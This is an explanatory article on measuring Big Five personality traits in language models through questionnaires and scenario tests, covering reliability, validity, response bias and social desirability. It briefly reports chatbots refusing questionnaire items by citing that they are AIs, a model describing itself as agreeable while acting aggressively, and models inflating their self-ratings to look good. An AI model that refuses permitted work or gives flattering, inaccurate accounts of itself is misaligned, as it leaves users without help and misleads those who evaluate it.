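# Measuring Big Five Personality Traits in Language Models: Scenario-Based Ratings and Questionnaires

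## The Big Five and the requirements of measurement

The Big Five are five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN). Researchers have also applied them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The older method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people and score its answers about itself. More recently, researchers have put models in concrete situations, such as a colleague asking for a favour at a bad moment, and scored what the models choose or write. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, note that developers can use such scores to follow how behaviour changes from one model version to the next, and users can use them to judge whether a model's working style suits them.

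It is easy to get a chatbot to give a number from 1 to 5. Whether that number measures anything depends on what a trait is, how well the test works, and what exactly the tester has tested.

### The traits and their facets

The Big Five grew out of a search for dictionary words that describe people. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert carried it out in 1936, starting from a list of almost 18,000 words. The search was based on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that if a difference between people matters, language will have a word for it. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a textbook module, explains that many of these words overlap, and that researchers used factor analysis to find out which. This statistical method looks for ratings that rise and fall together. If people who are rated high on "friendly" also tend to be rated high on "sociable" and "gregarious", one dimension can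 replace all three words. Five dimensions were enough to summarise most of the list. Because they summarise how humans differ, in words that humans use about each other, the procedure doesn't guarantee that language models differ along the same dimensions.

Each trait divides into facets, which are narrower components. No list of facets has general acceptance, but many researchers use the six per trait that Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, set out for a free questionnaire of 120 items, the IPIP-NEO-120. To see what the traits could mean in a chatbot, suppose a user writes: "I have to give a toast at my brother's wedding on Saturday and I've written nothing. Can you help?" Replies from the two ends of each trait might run like this:

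| Trait | Facets | A high reply | A low reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: appetite for new ideas, art and experience | imagination, artistic interests, emotionality, adventurousness, intellect, liberalism | "What if you gave it as a weather report on their years together? Or built it around one object from your childhood?" | "The usual order works: who you are, one story about him, a word to the couple, raise the glass." |
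| Conscientiousness: care, order and hard work | self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline, cautiousness | "Draft tonight, cuts tomorrow, two read-throughs aloud before Saturday. First, how long should it last, and what should we leave out?" | "Here's something rough. Fill in the names and it should do." |
| Extraversion: sociability, energy and a dominant style | friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking, cheerfulness | "A wedding toast, brilliant! Tell me everything about the two of them and let's get that room laughing." | "Yes. Send me a few facts about him and I'll write a draft." |
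| Agreeableness: warmth and willingness to go along with others | trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty, sympathy | "Of course. Plenty of people leave this late. We'll keep whatever sounds like you." | "You have known the date for months. Send me the facts and don't argue with the cuts." |
| Neuroticism: proneness to worry, anger and low mood | anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation, vulnerability | "Saturday? That's very close. I'm worried anything I suggest will fall flat in front of everyone." | "That's enough time. Let's start with one story about him." |

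The replies overlap more than the rows suggest. "Don't argue with the cuts" is disagreeable, but it is also assertive, and assertiveness is a facet of extraversion. Human answers overlap too. When Kajonius and Johnson analysed answers from 320,128 Americans, assertiveness was more closely associated with conscientiousness (a loading, or strength of association, of .53) than with extraversion (.25). In a second analysis, modesty had almost no connection with the rest of agreeableness (.13). Two tests labelled "agreeableness" can therefore measure different facets and give different results without either being wrong.

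### A pattern across situations

Giving one wedding toast doesn't show that a person has a trait. Noba gives three conditions for a trait: the person behaves fairly consistently across situations, stays fairly stable over time, and differs from other people in that behavior. The first condition was the most disputed. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out that a child who cheats on tests at school may follow every rule in a game and never lie to a parent, and he doubted that a general trait of honesty linked these behaviors.

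*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* summarises a later study of Dutch students, which attributed about 20% of the variance in Big Five behaviour to the person and about 12% to the situation. Another 20% came from the particular combination of person and situation. For example, one student might be agreeable in a quarrel and difficult in a game, while another is the reverse. Many psychologists now think of a trait as a distribution of behaviour, so an extravert is outgoing more often than other people, but not always. According to *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, what people report of a single moment correlates only about .21 with their trait extraversion, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. The results of a test with only a few scenarios therefore depend heavily on which scenarios its author wrote.

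Zhao and colleagues used the textbook conditions to test which features of AI agents' behavior qualify as traits. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. From 27,803 logs of 80 models, the researchers computed 318 features, such as how often an agent plans or how emotional its wording is. A feature had to come out similarly in two random halves of the logs for a task (a corrected correlation of at least .7). Differences between models on that feature had to carry over from one task to another (an average correlation of at least .3) and account for at least a tenth of its variance. Although the last two thresholds are low, only 79 features, about a quarter, passed.

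A model's measured profile also depends on the kind of request. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, wrote 3,200 scenarios for 20 patterns of behaviour, three of them facets of conscientiousness and most of the others forms of risk-taking, impulsiveness, gullibility or honesty. The model chose for itself in some scenarios, advised a user in others, and carried out the task in the rest. Two halves of the scenarios within one kind of request gave nearly the same profile (a correlation of .93), but the correlation between first-person choices and tasks was only .63. For example, a model may say it would sort the files first but not sort them when given the task.

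### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. A tester can run the same test twice or compare two raters. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, reworded each question without changing its meaning and counted how often the model's answer changed. For tests with many items, the statements or questions that make up the test, the usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which captures how well the items agree with each other:

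$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σ<sub>i</sub>² the variance of the answers to item *i* across respondents, and σ<sub>X</sub>² the variance of the total score. The more strongly the items correlate, the smaller the sum of their variances is relative to the variance of the total, and the closer alpha gets to 1. For example, if three items each have a variance of 1 and correlate .5 with one another, the total has a variance of 6 and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = .75. Twelve items with the same variances and correlations give .92, so a test can have a high alpha just because it is long. Before calculating alpha, the tester reverses the scores on reverse-keyed items, those on which agreement indicates the low end of the trait, such as "Rush into things" for cautiousness. If the items still correlate negatively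 on average, alpha is negative.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, treated .70 as the minimum alpha. But alpha needs variation among respondents, and it is not obvious what counts as a respondent when the subject is one model. The 2023 study created 1,250 respondents by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five wordings of the answer scale. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared 25 different models instead. The first alpha shows whether one model's answers to different items vary together as its prompt changes, while the second shows whether the items rank different models similarly, and a high value of one does not imply a high value of the other. One model in the 2023 study gave the same answer to two items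 under all 1,250 prompts. Those items therefore had no variance, and the researchers had to drop them to compute alpha.

### Validity

A test can produce reliable scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. Professional testing standards in the United States, which Shepard (2016) discusses, define validity as how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. The same score may therefore be valid as a description of how a model describes itself but not as a prediction of what it will do. Contreras's questionnaire for language models reached an alpha of at least .93 on all five scales, but its scores correlated on average only .09 with the ratings that 151 people gave to the same models' replies.

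Psychologists gather several kinds of evidence for a test's validity. Content validity is how fully the items cover the trait. A conscientiousness test that asked only about tidiness would lack it, because it would leave out duty, effort and caution. Lee and colleagues checked the content validity of their test by having GPT-4 assign each item to a facet and measuring how evenly the items were spread across the facets.

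Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other measures of the same trait, so two extraversion tests should rank respondents in much the same order. Discriminant validity means that a test is distinct from measures of other traits, so extraversion scores should correlate more strongly with a second extraversion test than with an agreeableness test. Serapio-García and colleagues tested both by giving models a 300-item questionnaire and a 44-item one. They required a correlation of at least .60 between matching scales, and required matching scales to correlate higher than mismatched ones by an average of .40. Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, scored .90 and .51.

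Predictive validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test. A high conscientiousness score, for instance, should predict that the model checks its figures without being told to. The 2023 study reports good results for criterion validity, the broader notion of how a test relates to outside measures that theory connects with the trait. However, its outside measures were 11 more questionnaire scales, on aggression, mood, values and creativity, which the same models filled in. A model that has learned from its training text that agreeable people deny hitting others will produce the expected correlation. The correlation is therefore evidence that the model describes itself coherently, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves, which researchers have to observe separately.

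### Base model, assistant or persona

A personality score must also describe a particular subject, which for a language model could be the base model, the instruction-tuned assistant or a prompted persona. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it responds to a questionnaire by continuing the document, which could have had any author. An instruction-tuned model is the same model after further training to act as an assistant, and by default it answers in that assistant's character. Users or developers can add a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a described character.

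Base models answer questionnaires inconsistently. Serapio-García and colleagues found alphas from −.55 for conscientiousness to .67 for agreeableness in PaLM 62B, a base model, and from .84 to .96 in its instruction-tuned counterpart. Much of what a questionnaire measures therefore seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. That assistant is itself a character of sorts. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers computed directions in a model's internal activity for 275 roles, including an editor and a jester, and located the default assistant among them.

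Many studies don't clearly separate the assistant from the personas it plays. The 2023 study instructed the model to match a description for each of its 1,250 respondents, such as a person who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Its scores therefore describe a model playing 50 briefly described people. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) comes closer to measuring the assistant as users meet it. It tests 12 instruction-tuned models, each with three default system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), three randomness settings and three random seeds.

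A persona's trait score also partly reflects the model playing it, because a persona prompt does not fully replace the model's default behavior. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed decisions from simulated stories with and without the character's description. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. In one out of six, the model kept to its default even though the character would have favored something else.

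### Who supplies the score

The methods differ most usefully in where the number comes from. Take agreeableness, and a colleague who asks for help an hour before the model's own deadline:

| Who or what supplies the score | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model itself | The model rates "I love to help others" from 1 to 5 |
| An answer key | The model picks "help now" or "finish my own work first"; the test's author has marked the first as high in advance |
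| A person or an LLM judge | The model writes its reply to the colleague, and a reader rates how agreeable it is |
| The model's probabilities | The researcher writes a warm reply and a curt one and computes how probable the model makes each |

Psychologists distinguish self-reports from ratings by others, which they call informant data, and from direct observation of behaviour. Liu and colleagues count choices between fixed actions as behaviour. This is reasonable to a degree, though choosing an action in an imagined office is still quite different from working in one. Ratings by others reflect the rater's own biases, so *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) stresses the value of using several raters. The same problem applies to an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's text.

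The last row needs care because longer replies get lower probabilities unless the researcher corrects for length. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the probability of a whole prepared reply is the product of these probabilities along it. A method that uses probabilities can still be self-report. Serapio-García and colleagues read their questionnaire answers off the probabilities of the options on the answer scale, which gave them the model's rating of itself without sampling.

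A rating given in response to a scenario and the question "How likely would you be to help, from 1 to 5?" is also a self-report. Although the situation is concrete, the model only describes what it would do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, treat even ratings of very specific statements as self-reports. Before a card game about risk, their models rated the statement "I intend to flip cards carefully", which is far closer to the game than "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The researchers counted both ratings as self-reports and measured behaviour by the cards the models turned over.

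## How questionnaires are given to language models

To give a model a questionnaire, a researcher turns each item into a prompt, collects a rating from 1 to 5, and averages the ratings for each trait. The choices made at each step can change the score.

### Choosing an inventory

Psychologists call a questionnaire of this kind an inventory. Three are common in work on language models:

| Inventory | Items per trait | Example |
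|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 (Big Five Inventory) | 8 to 10 | "I see myself as someone who is talkative" |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 24 | "I believe that I am better than others" |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 60 | "I prefer variety to routine" |

The BFI-44 comes from the lexical tradition, so its items are mostly adjectives and short phrases. The two IPIP-NEO inventories are free counterparts of a commercial questionnaire. Their items are more about habits and preferences, and there are enough of them to score all 30 facets. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that adjectives may suit language models better, which would make the IPIP-NEO the harder test.

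### From item to answer

A prompt usually contains an instruction, the item and the answer scale. In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024) told the model that a question would test its personality and asked for only a single number in reply. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) put the items in the second person and asked the model how accurately statements such as "You love to help others" described it, from A ("Very Accurate") to E ("Very Inaccurate").

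Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer questionnaire items, saying that they are AIs, so researchers word their prompts to prevent this. Sorokovikova and colleagues added "Answer as if you were a person" in half of their conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues told the model that it was a participant in a personality study and should not mention being an AI. Such wording also changes the question, because a model that answers as a person may describe a typical person rather than the assistant. In Sorokovikova and colleagues' study, the added sentence lowered the openness score of Mixtral, an open-weight model, from 3.75 to 3.42 at the lowest randomness setting. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, repeated a question until the reply was a valid number, so their scores do not reflect refusals.

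The researcher must also decide whether the model sees its earlier answers. Serapio-García and colleagues put every item in a fresh prompt, which rules out effects of item order. Asking the items in one running conversation is closer to how people take a questionnaire, since they answer in sequence and remember what they have said. But once the transcript shows a 5 for "talkative", the model may be more likely to rate "quiet" low, so the items may agree better than they would if asked separately. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) shuffled the BFI-44 and presented 17 to 27 items at a time. Kocielnik and colleagues asked for all 44 answers in one reply.

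The researcher can either let the model write a number or look up the probability it assigns to each of the five options and take the most probable one. Suppose the probabilities of 1 to 5 are .05, .10, .20, .40 and .25. The second method always gives 4, while written answers vary and average 3.7 over many runs. The difference may be small in practice, since *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* found no significant difference in average scores between the two methods.

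Serapio-García and colleagues preferred the probabilities because they are reproducible, though they acknowledge that written answers might reflect a model's behaviour more realistically. When a model's developer did not make the probabilities available, they used software that restricted the output to the permitted answers. This prevents the model from declining a question, even if the question fits it poorly.

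### Computing a trait score

A trait score is the average of the answers to that trait's items, after the researcher has reversed the reverse-keyed ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, reversing means subtracting the answer from 6:

$$S_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} y_i, \qquad y_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if item } i \text{ is positively keyed} \\ 6 - x_i & \text{if item } i \text{ is reverse-keyed} \end{cases}$$

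Here *d* is the trait, *N<sub>d</sub>* the number of its items and *x<sub>i</sub>* the model's answer to item *i*. *Open Models, Closed Minds?* (2024) prints the full key for the BFI-44, in which three of the eight extraversion items are reverse-keyed. A shortened example with four of the eight, in the wording that *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) uses, might look like this:

| "I see myself as someone who..." | Key | Answer | Scored as |
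|---|---|---|---|
| is talkative | positive | 4 | 4 |
| has an assertive personality | positive | 4 | 4 |
| is reserved | reverse | 3 | 3 |
| tends to be quiet | reverse | 2 | 4 |

The scored answers add up to 15, so the extraversion score is 15/4 = 3.75. If the researcher forgot to reverse the last two items, it would be 3.25.

A model that answered 4 to all four items would score 4, 4, 2 and 2, which averages 3. A model that answered 3 to every item would have the same average. Because the average can't distinguish a moderate self-description from agreement with every item, Jiang and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the scored answers within each trait. For BART, an early language model, they found an average openness of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.00, which is possible on this scale only if half of the scored answers are 1 and half are 5. A model that gave the same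 extreme answer to every item would produce this result if half the items were reverse-keyed.

### The first studies

Most of the models in the earliest studies could not reliably follow an instruction such as "answer from 1 to 5". In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) therefore turned a 50-item questionnaire into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. BERT and GPT-2 had to complete "I am ___ the life of the party" with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always", and the most probable word counted as the answer. All the scores fell within 26 percentile points of the median in a sample of about a million people. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) let models respond to 50 items in free text and used a classifier to turn the text into trait scores.

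Jiang and colleagues compared six models with 619,150 people who had taken the IPIP-NEO-120. They argued that a model has a personality only if its answers within a trait are about as consistent as a person's. The standard deviation of people's answers within a trait averaged between 0.99 and 1.06, depending on the trait. For Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, it ranged from 0.87 to 1.08. They also said GPT-3.5 had human-level consistency, but their figures don't support this. GPT-3.5's standard deviations ranged from 1.22 to 1.76, and on four of the five traits they were higher than those of GPT-Neo, a base model.

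By 2024 researchers were comparing the personality profiles of different models. *AI Psychometrics* gave the BFI-44 to six English language models and found their profiles surprisingly alike. Sorokovikova and colleagues found more variety with the IPIP-NEO-120. GPT-4 and Mixtral scored above 4 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, while Llama 2's scores were closer to the middle of the scale, at about 2.7 for agreeableness.

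### A population of simulated respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether such scores meet the standards used for testing people. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

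Each simulated respondent was a combination of biography and wording. All 1,250 respondents took the IPIP-NEO-300, the BFI-44 and the 11 further scales, giving 523,750 answers per model. Because every test used the same combinations, the researchers could pair each respondent's extraversion score on the IPIP-NEO-300 with their score on the BFI-44.

The biographies come from a collection of dialogues and are mostly about jobs, pets, food and music, but several come close to answering the questionnaire. One includes "I'm usually very shy" and another "People notice how organized I am". A model that uses such a sentence consistently will produce matching scores on two inventories, so some of the agreement between inventories comes from the biographies' wording. Each biography also appears 25 times, so the number of distinct respondents is smaller than it appears. The researchers judged the variation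 not random enough for a conventional factor analysis.

A selection of the results shows how much depended on training:

| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Same trait, two inventories | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −.63 to .07 | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .81 to .93 | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .29 to .53 | .28 | .20 | .09 |
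| Flan-PaLM 8B | .75 to .93 | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .95 to .98 | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .88 to .95 | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .95 to .97 | .90 | .42 | .48 |

The third and fourth columns are average correlations between the IPIP-NEO-300 and the BFI-44. All the base models failed the checks for convergent and discriminant validity. Among instruction-tuned models of one family, larger ones generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were highly reliable and its scores on the two inventories agreed well, but its scores for different traits also rose and fell together. The difference between its convergent and discriminant correlations was .28, below the required .40, so its five scores were less distinct than one would expect from their separate labels.

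The study also required at least .70 on two reliability indices besides alpha. One of them, McDonald's omega, estimates how far a scale's items reflect a single factor. Despite its poor alphas, the base model PaLM 62B had an omega close to 1 on every trait, so its reliability would have looked excellent if the study had reported only omega.

To test criterion validity, the researchers checked whether the scores correlated with the 11 other scales as they do in people. Conscientiousness in people correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security, and in Flan-PaLM 540B these correlations were .74, .73 and .59. As in people, extraversion in the larger instruction-tuned models correlated with reports of positive emotion.

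### Shaping the traits

The researchers then tried to set the traits through prompts. They assembled 104 adjectives that mark the high or low end of a trait, such as "talkative" and "silent" for extraversion, and added qualifiers to vary the intensity. At level 1 of 9 the simulated person was "extremely silent", at level 4 "a bit silent" and at level 9 "extremely talkative". Combining five traits, nine levels and the 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts, and the model took the IPIP-NEO-300 under each.

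In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested trait level and the resulting score was at least .80. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values. In GPT-4o, the median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest. Weaker models followed the order but covered little of the scale. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores moved by 0.78 points on average. Setting all five traits to an extreme at once reduced GPT-4o's average range from about 3.5 points to 2.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from about 2.5 to 1.

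Until then, the researchers had only checked questionnaire results against other questionnaires. To look for the traits in ordinary writing, they gave the same 2,250 descriptions to four large models and asked them to write Facebook status updates. Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on social media updates, then estimated the writer's personality. One biography describes a 32-year-old who lives with his parents and plays video games all day. With neuroticism set to its lowest level, Flan-PaLM 540B wrote a long post about how blessed he is to live at home and how little he wants a job.

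The questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with the estimates from the posts. The researchers point out that the corresponding figure for people is only .38, but the two figures are hard to compare. The model produced both its answers and its posts from a prompt containing the same adjectives, while people answer questionnaires and write Facebook posts without such a prompt. The prompts also ranged from one extreme of each trait to the other, and a wider spread of respondents tends to raise a correlation. The result does show that a description can control both a model's answers and its writing. Showing that the questionnaire adds information would require comparing prompts with the same trait adjectives and checking whether the remaining differences in score still matched the posts.

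### The case for questionnaires

Twenty runs of the BFI-44 require only 880 one-digit answers and no human raters, so a developer could repeat them for every new version of a model. The items are public, so anyone can see which ones make up a score, and psychologists have studied them for decades. A researcher who suspects that one badly fitting item caused an odd result can remove that item and recalculate the score.

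Established questionnaires also have published human norms to compare a model's scores against. Sakai and colleagues gave the BFI-44 to GPT-5 and obtained an agreeableness score of 4.27. The human sample they used had an average of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 0.72, which places GPT-5 near the 80th percentile if human scores are roughly normally distributed. A home-made scenario test has no such norms until someone collects human data for it.

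The scores are also repeatable. Over 20 runs, Sakai and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39 for three OpenAI models. They contrast these with human values of 0.66 to 0.90 and conclude that the models' scores are stable. This contrast exaggerates the stability, because the human figures measure differences between people, while the models' figures measure how much one model's scores vary when it retakes the test. A fair comparison would use one person who retakes the questionnaire.

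Repeating one procedure also gives little indication of what a different procedure would find. Sorokovikova and colleagues measured Mixtral 8x7B's extraversion at between 3.67 and 3.88 on the IPIP-NEO-120, and five repetitions under the same settings made no visible difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports 2.14 for the same model on the BFI-44. The two studies used different inventories and prompts, and the model appears somewhat outgoing in the first and distinctly introverted in the second.

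### Portraying a trait and having one

The strongest evidence for questionnaires comes from models playing characters, and it doesn't apply to the default assistant. A model that played every described character perfectly but answered at random without a description would pass every check of reliability and validity in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, even though its default assistant had no stable traits. Conversely, an assistant with a very steady manner might fail because it plays characters poorly.

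If a few adjectives can move GPT-4o's extraversion score from one end of the scale to the other, the scores reflect the adjectives and the model's skill in applying them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics*, a persona prompt raised Mixtral's extraversion score from 2.14 to 5, and only the original score could describe the assistant itself. Karra and colleagues had excluded instruction-tuned models from their study partly because such models can learn to adopt any desired personality.

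High consistency may be a sign that a model is portraying a personality. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, had GPT-4 play real people whose Big Five profiles they knew. The model's scores closely matched those people's scores, but its answers were more consistent and fell more neatly into separate factors. A real person may be punctual but leave the kitchen in a mess, whereas a model that has learned which statements belong to "conscientious" can answer them all alike. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, argue that simulated respondents must not only produce plausible scores but also vary as people do and show the same relations between traits.

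Convincing questionnaire answers also do not guarantee that a model will portray the same personality in other text. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) obtained reliabilities above .85 from persona-prompted models, yet most of those models tended to write like calm people even when the prompt called for high neuroticism. Serapio-García says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and then behave aggressively in a task with the same prompts.

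A questionnaire study of the default assistant has to leave out the persona and vary things that should not matter, such as the wording, the order of the items and the choice of inventory. Sakai and colleagues came closer to this in their first experiment, which assigned no persona. They found that conscientiousness scores rose from 4.12 in GPT-4o to 4.69 in GPT-5, and suggested that GPT-5's lower rate of invented facts might explain the increase. GPT-5 may also just have learned to describe itself as thorough, and testing this would require counting its mistakes.

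## What distorts a model's questionnaire answers

A model may rate "I love to help others" at 4 because the statement fits how it behaves. It may also give that answer because it rates most items at 4, because a 4 makes a good impression, because it saw the item and its scoring key in training, or because it is continuing a row of earlier 4s. The answer looks the same in each case, so researchers change one feature of the test at a time and see whether the score changes.

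### Leaning towards one end of the scale

Response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of a scale, or with one labelled option, whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate it from the trait with a simple model of an answer:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

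Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ<sub>i</sub> is the respondent's trait, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the response bias and ε<sub>ij</sub> is random noise. The sign *k<sub>j</sub>* is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement counts towards the high end of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item.

Suppose a respondent has an extraversion of 4 on a scale with midpoint 3. Without bias or noise, the formula gives 3 + 1 = 4 for "is talkative" and 3 − 1 = 2 for "tends to be quiet". The trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, but a bias of 0.5 raises both, to 4.5 and 2.5.

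Averaging over many items roughly cancels the noise. If *R<sub>f</sub>* is the mean answer to the forward items and *R<sub>r</sub>* the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before the researcher reverses them, then

$$R_f = \theta + b, \qquad R_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Solving for each gives the two estimates:

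$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{R_f - R_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - m$$

Take a model with a forward mean of 4.2 and a raw reverse mean of 3.6. It agrees that it is talkative, and it also agrees, a little less strongly, that it is quiet. Its estimated trait is 3 + 0.6/2 = 3.3, and its bias is 7.8/2 − 3 = 0.9. Under ordinary scoring, its extraversion would depend on the mix of items:

| Items in the test | Extraversion score |
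|---|---|
| Forward only | 4.2 |
| Three quarters forward | 3.75 |
| Half forward, half reverse-keyed | 3.3 |
| Reverse-keyed only | 2.4 |

The same answers could make the model look outgoing or withdrawn. Only the balanced test recovers the 3.3, because the bias raises half of its scored answers as much as it lowers the other half.

### Bias in 56 models

The correlation between respondents' mean agreement with the forward items and with the reverse-keyed items shows whether they differ mainly in their traits or in their bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in their traits, because those who agree more with the forward items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

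Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 46 open-weight models and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each item went into a fresh chat. For comparison they used the answers of 20,993 people. The correlations between forward and raw reverse means had opposite signs in the two groups:

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
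|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | .73 | .64 | .81 | .61 | .68 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents. That is 81 to 90% for the models, depending on the trait, and 9 to 16% for the people. Five of the models had answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the correlations still ranged from .55 to .74, which puts the share of bias at 78 to 87%.

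These percentages describe differences between models, so they can be large even when each model's bias is small. If similar training has made ten assistants about equally agreeable, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences in their scores. The proprietary models' typical bias was no larger than the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The result therefore casts more doubt on rankings of models than on a description of one capable model. Among the open-weight models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait.

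### When high reliability comes from bias

Meyer and colleagues coined the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which trait and bias point in opposite directions. This proportion is zero for a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items. On such a test, a model that tends to pick high or low numbers gets correspondingly high or low scores on every item. The items then correlate across models, and Cronbach's alpha is high even if the models' answers don't depend on the items' content.

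To test this, the researchers added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. Across the 29 measures, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items. Measures with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of .85 to .96, while consistency fell to about zero on balanced measures, with an alpha of −.52 on one task. In people, the same correlation was −.41, and balanced measures remained consistent. Leaving out the negated items changed the Big Five correlations by at most .08, so difficulty with words such as "not" doesn't explain the result.

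This seems to contradict Serapio-García and colleagues, who found alphas above .95 for some models on the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO-300. But they had one model portray many people, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared different models in their default state. A model may portray shy and sociable people coherently, even if different companies' default assistants differ mostly in how they use a five-point scale.

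Some of the 24 risk measures were choices between options, and these had the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers risk and a model that prefers the letter B will give the same answers. Tests in which a model chooses between two actions in a described situation need the same precaution.

The cause of the bias is unclear. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones. Training models to please users would not easily explain this, since any resulting tendency to agree should push them all the same way. A model may also prefer a word regardless of its meaning. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") and then as a yes/no question. In English, the models chose the second option ("void" or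 "no") 31 to 203% more often in the yes/no form. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means agreement, four of the five models still leaned towards "no". The German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern, and legal questions are not personality items, but a preference for one word could easily be mistaken for a low trait score.

Reverse-keyed items take work to write. As an easier alternative, Meyer and colleagues suggest leaving the items unchanged and reversing the answer scale for half of them, though they have not tested this. Reversing the scale for all the items did not help.

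### Giving the respectable answer

Social desirability is a tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. On the Big Five this usually means scoring high on everything except neuroticism. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for it by changing how much of a test a model could see. They divided a 100-item questionnaire into batches, began a new chat for each batch, and varied the batch size from 1 item to 20. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

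| Trait | 1 item per chat | 20 items per chat | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 (downwards) |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, which would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Llama 3 moved by 0.98, and every other model the researchers tested moved in the same direction.

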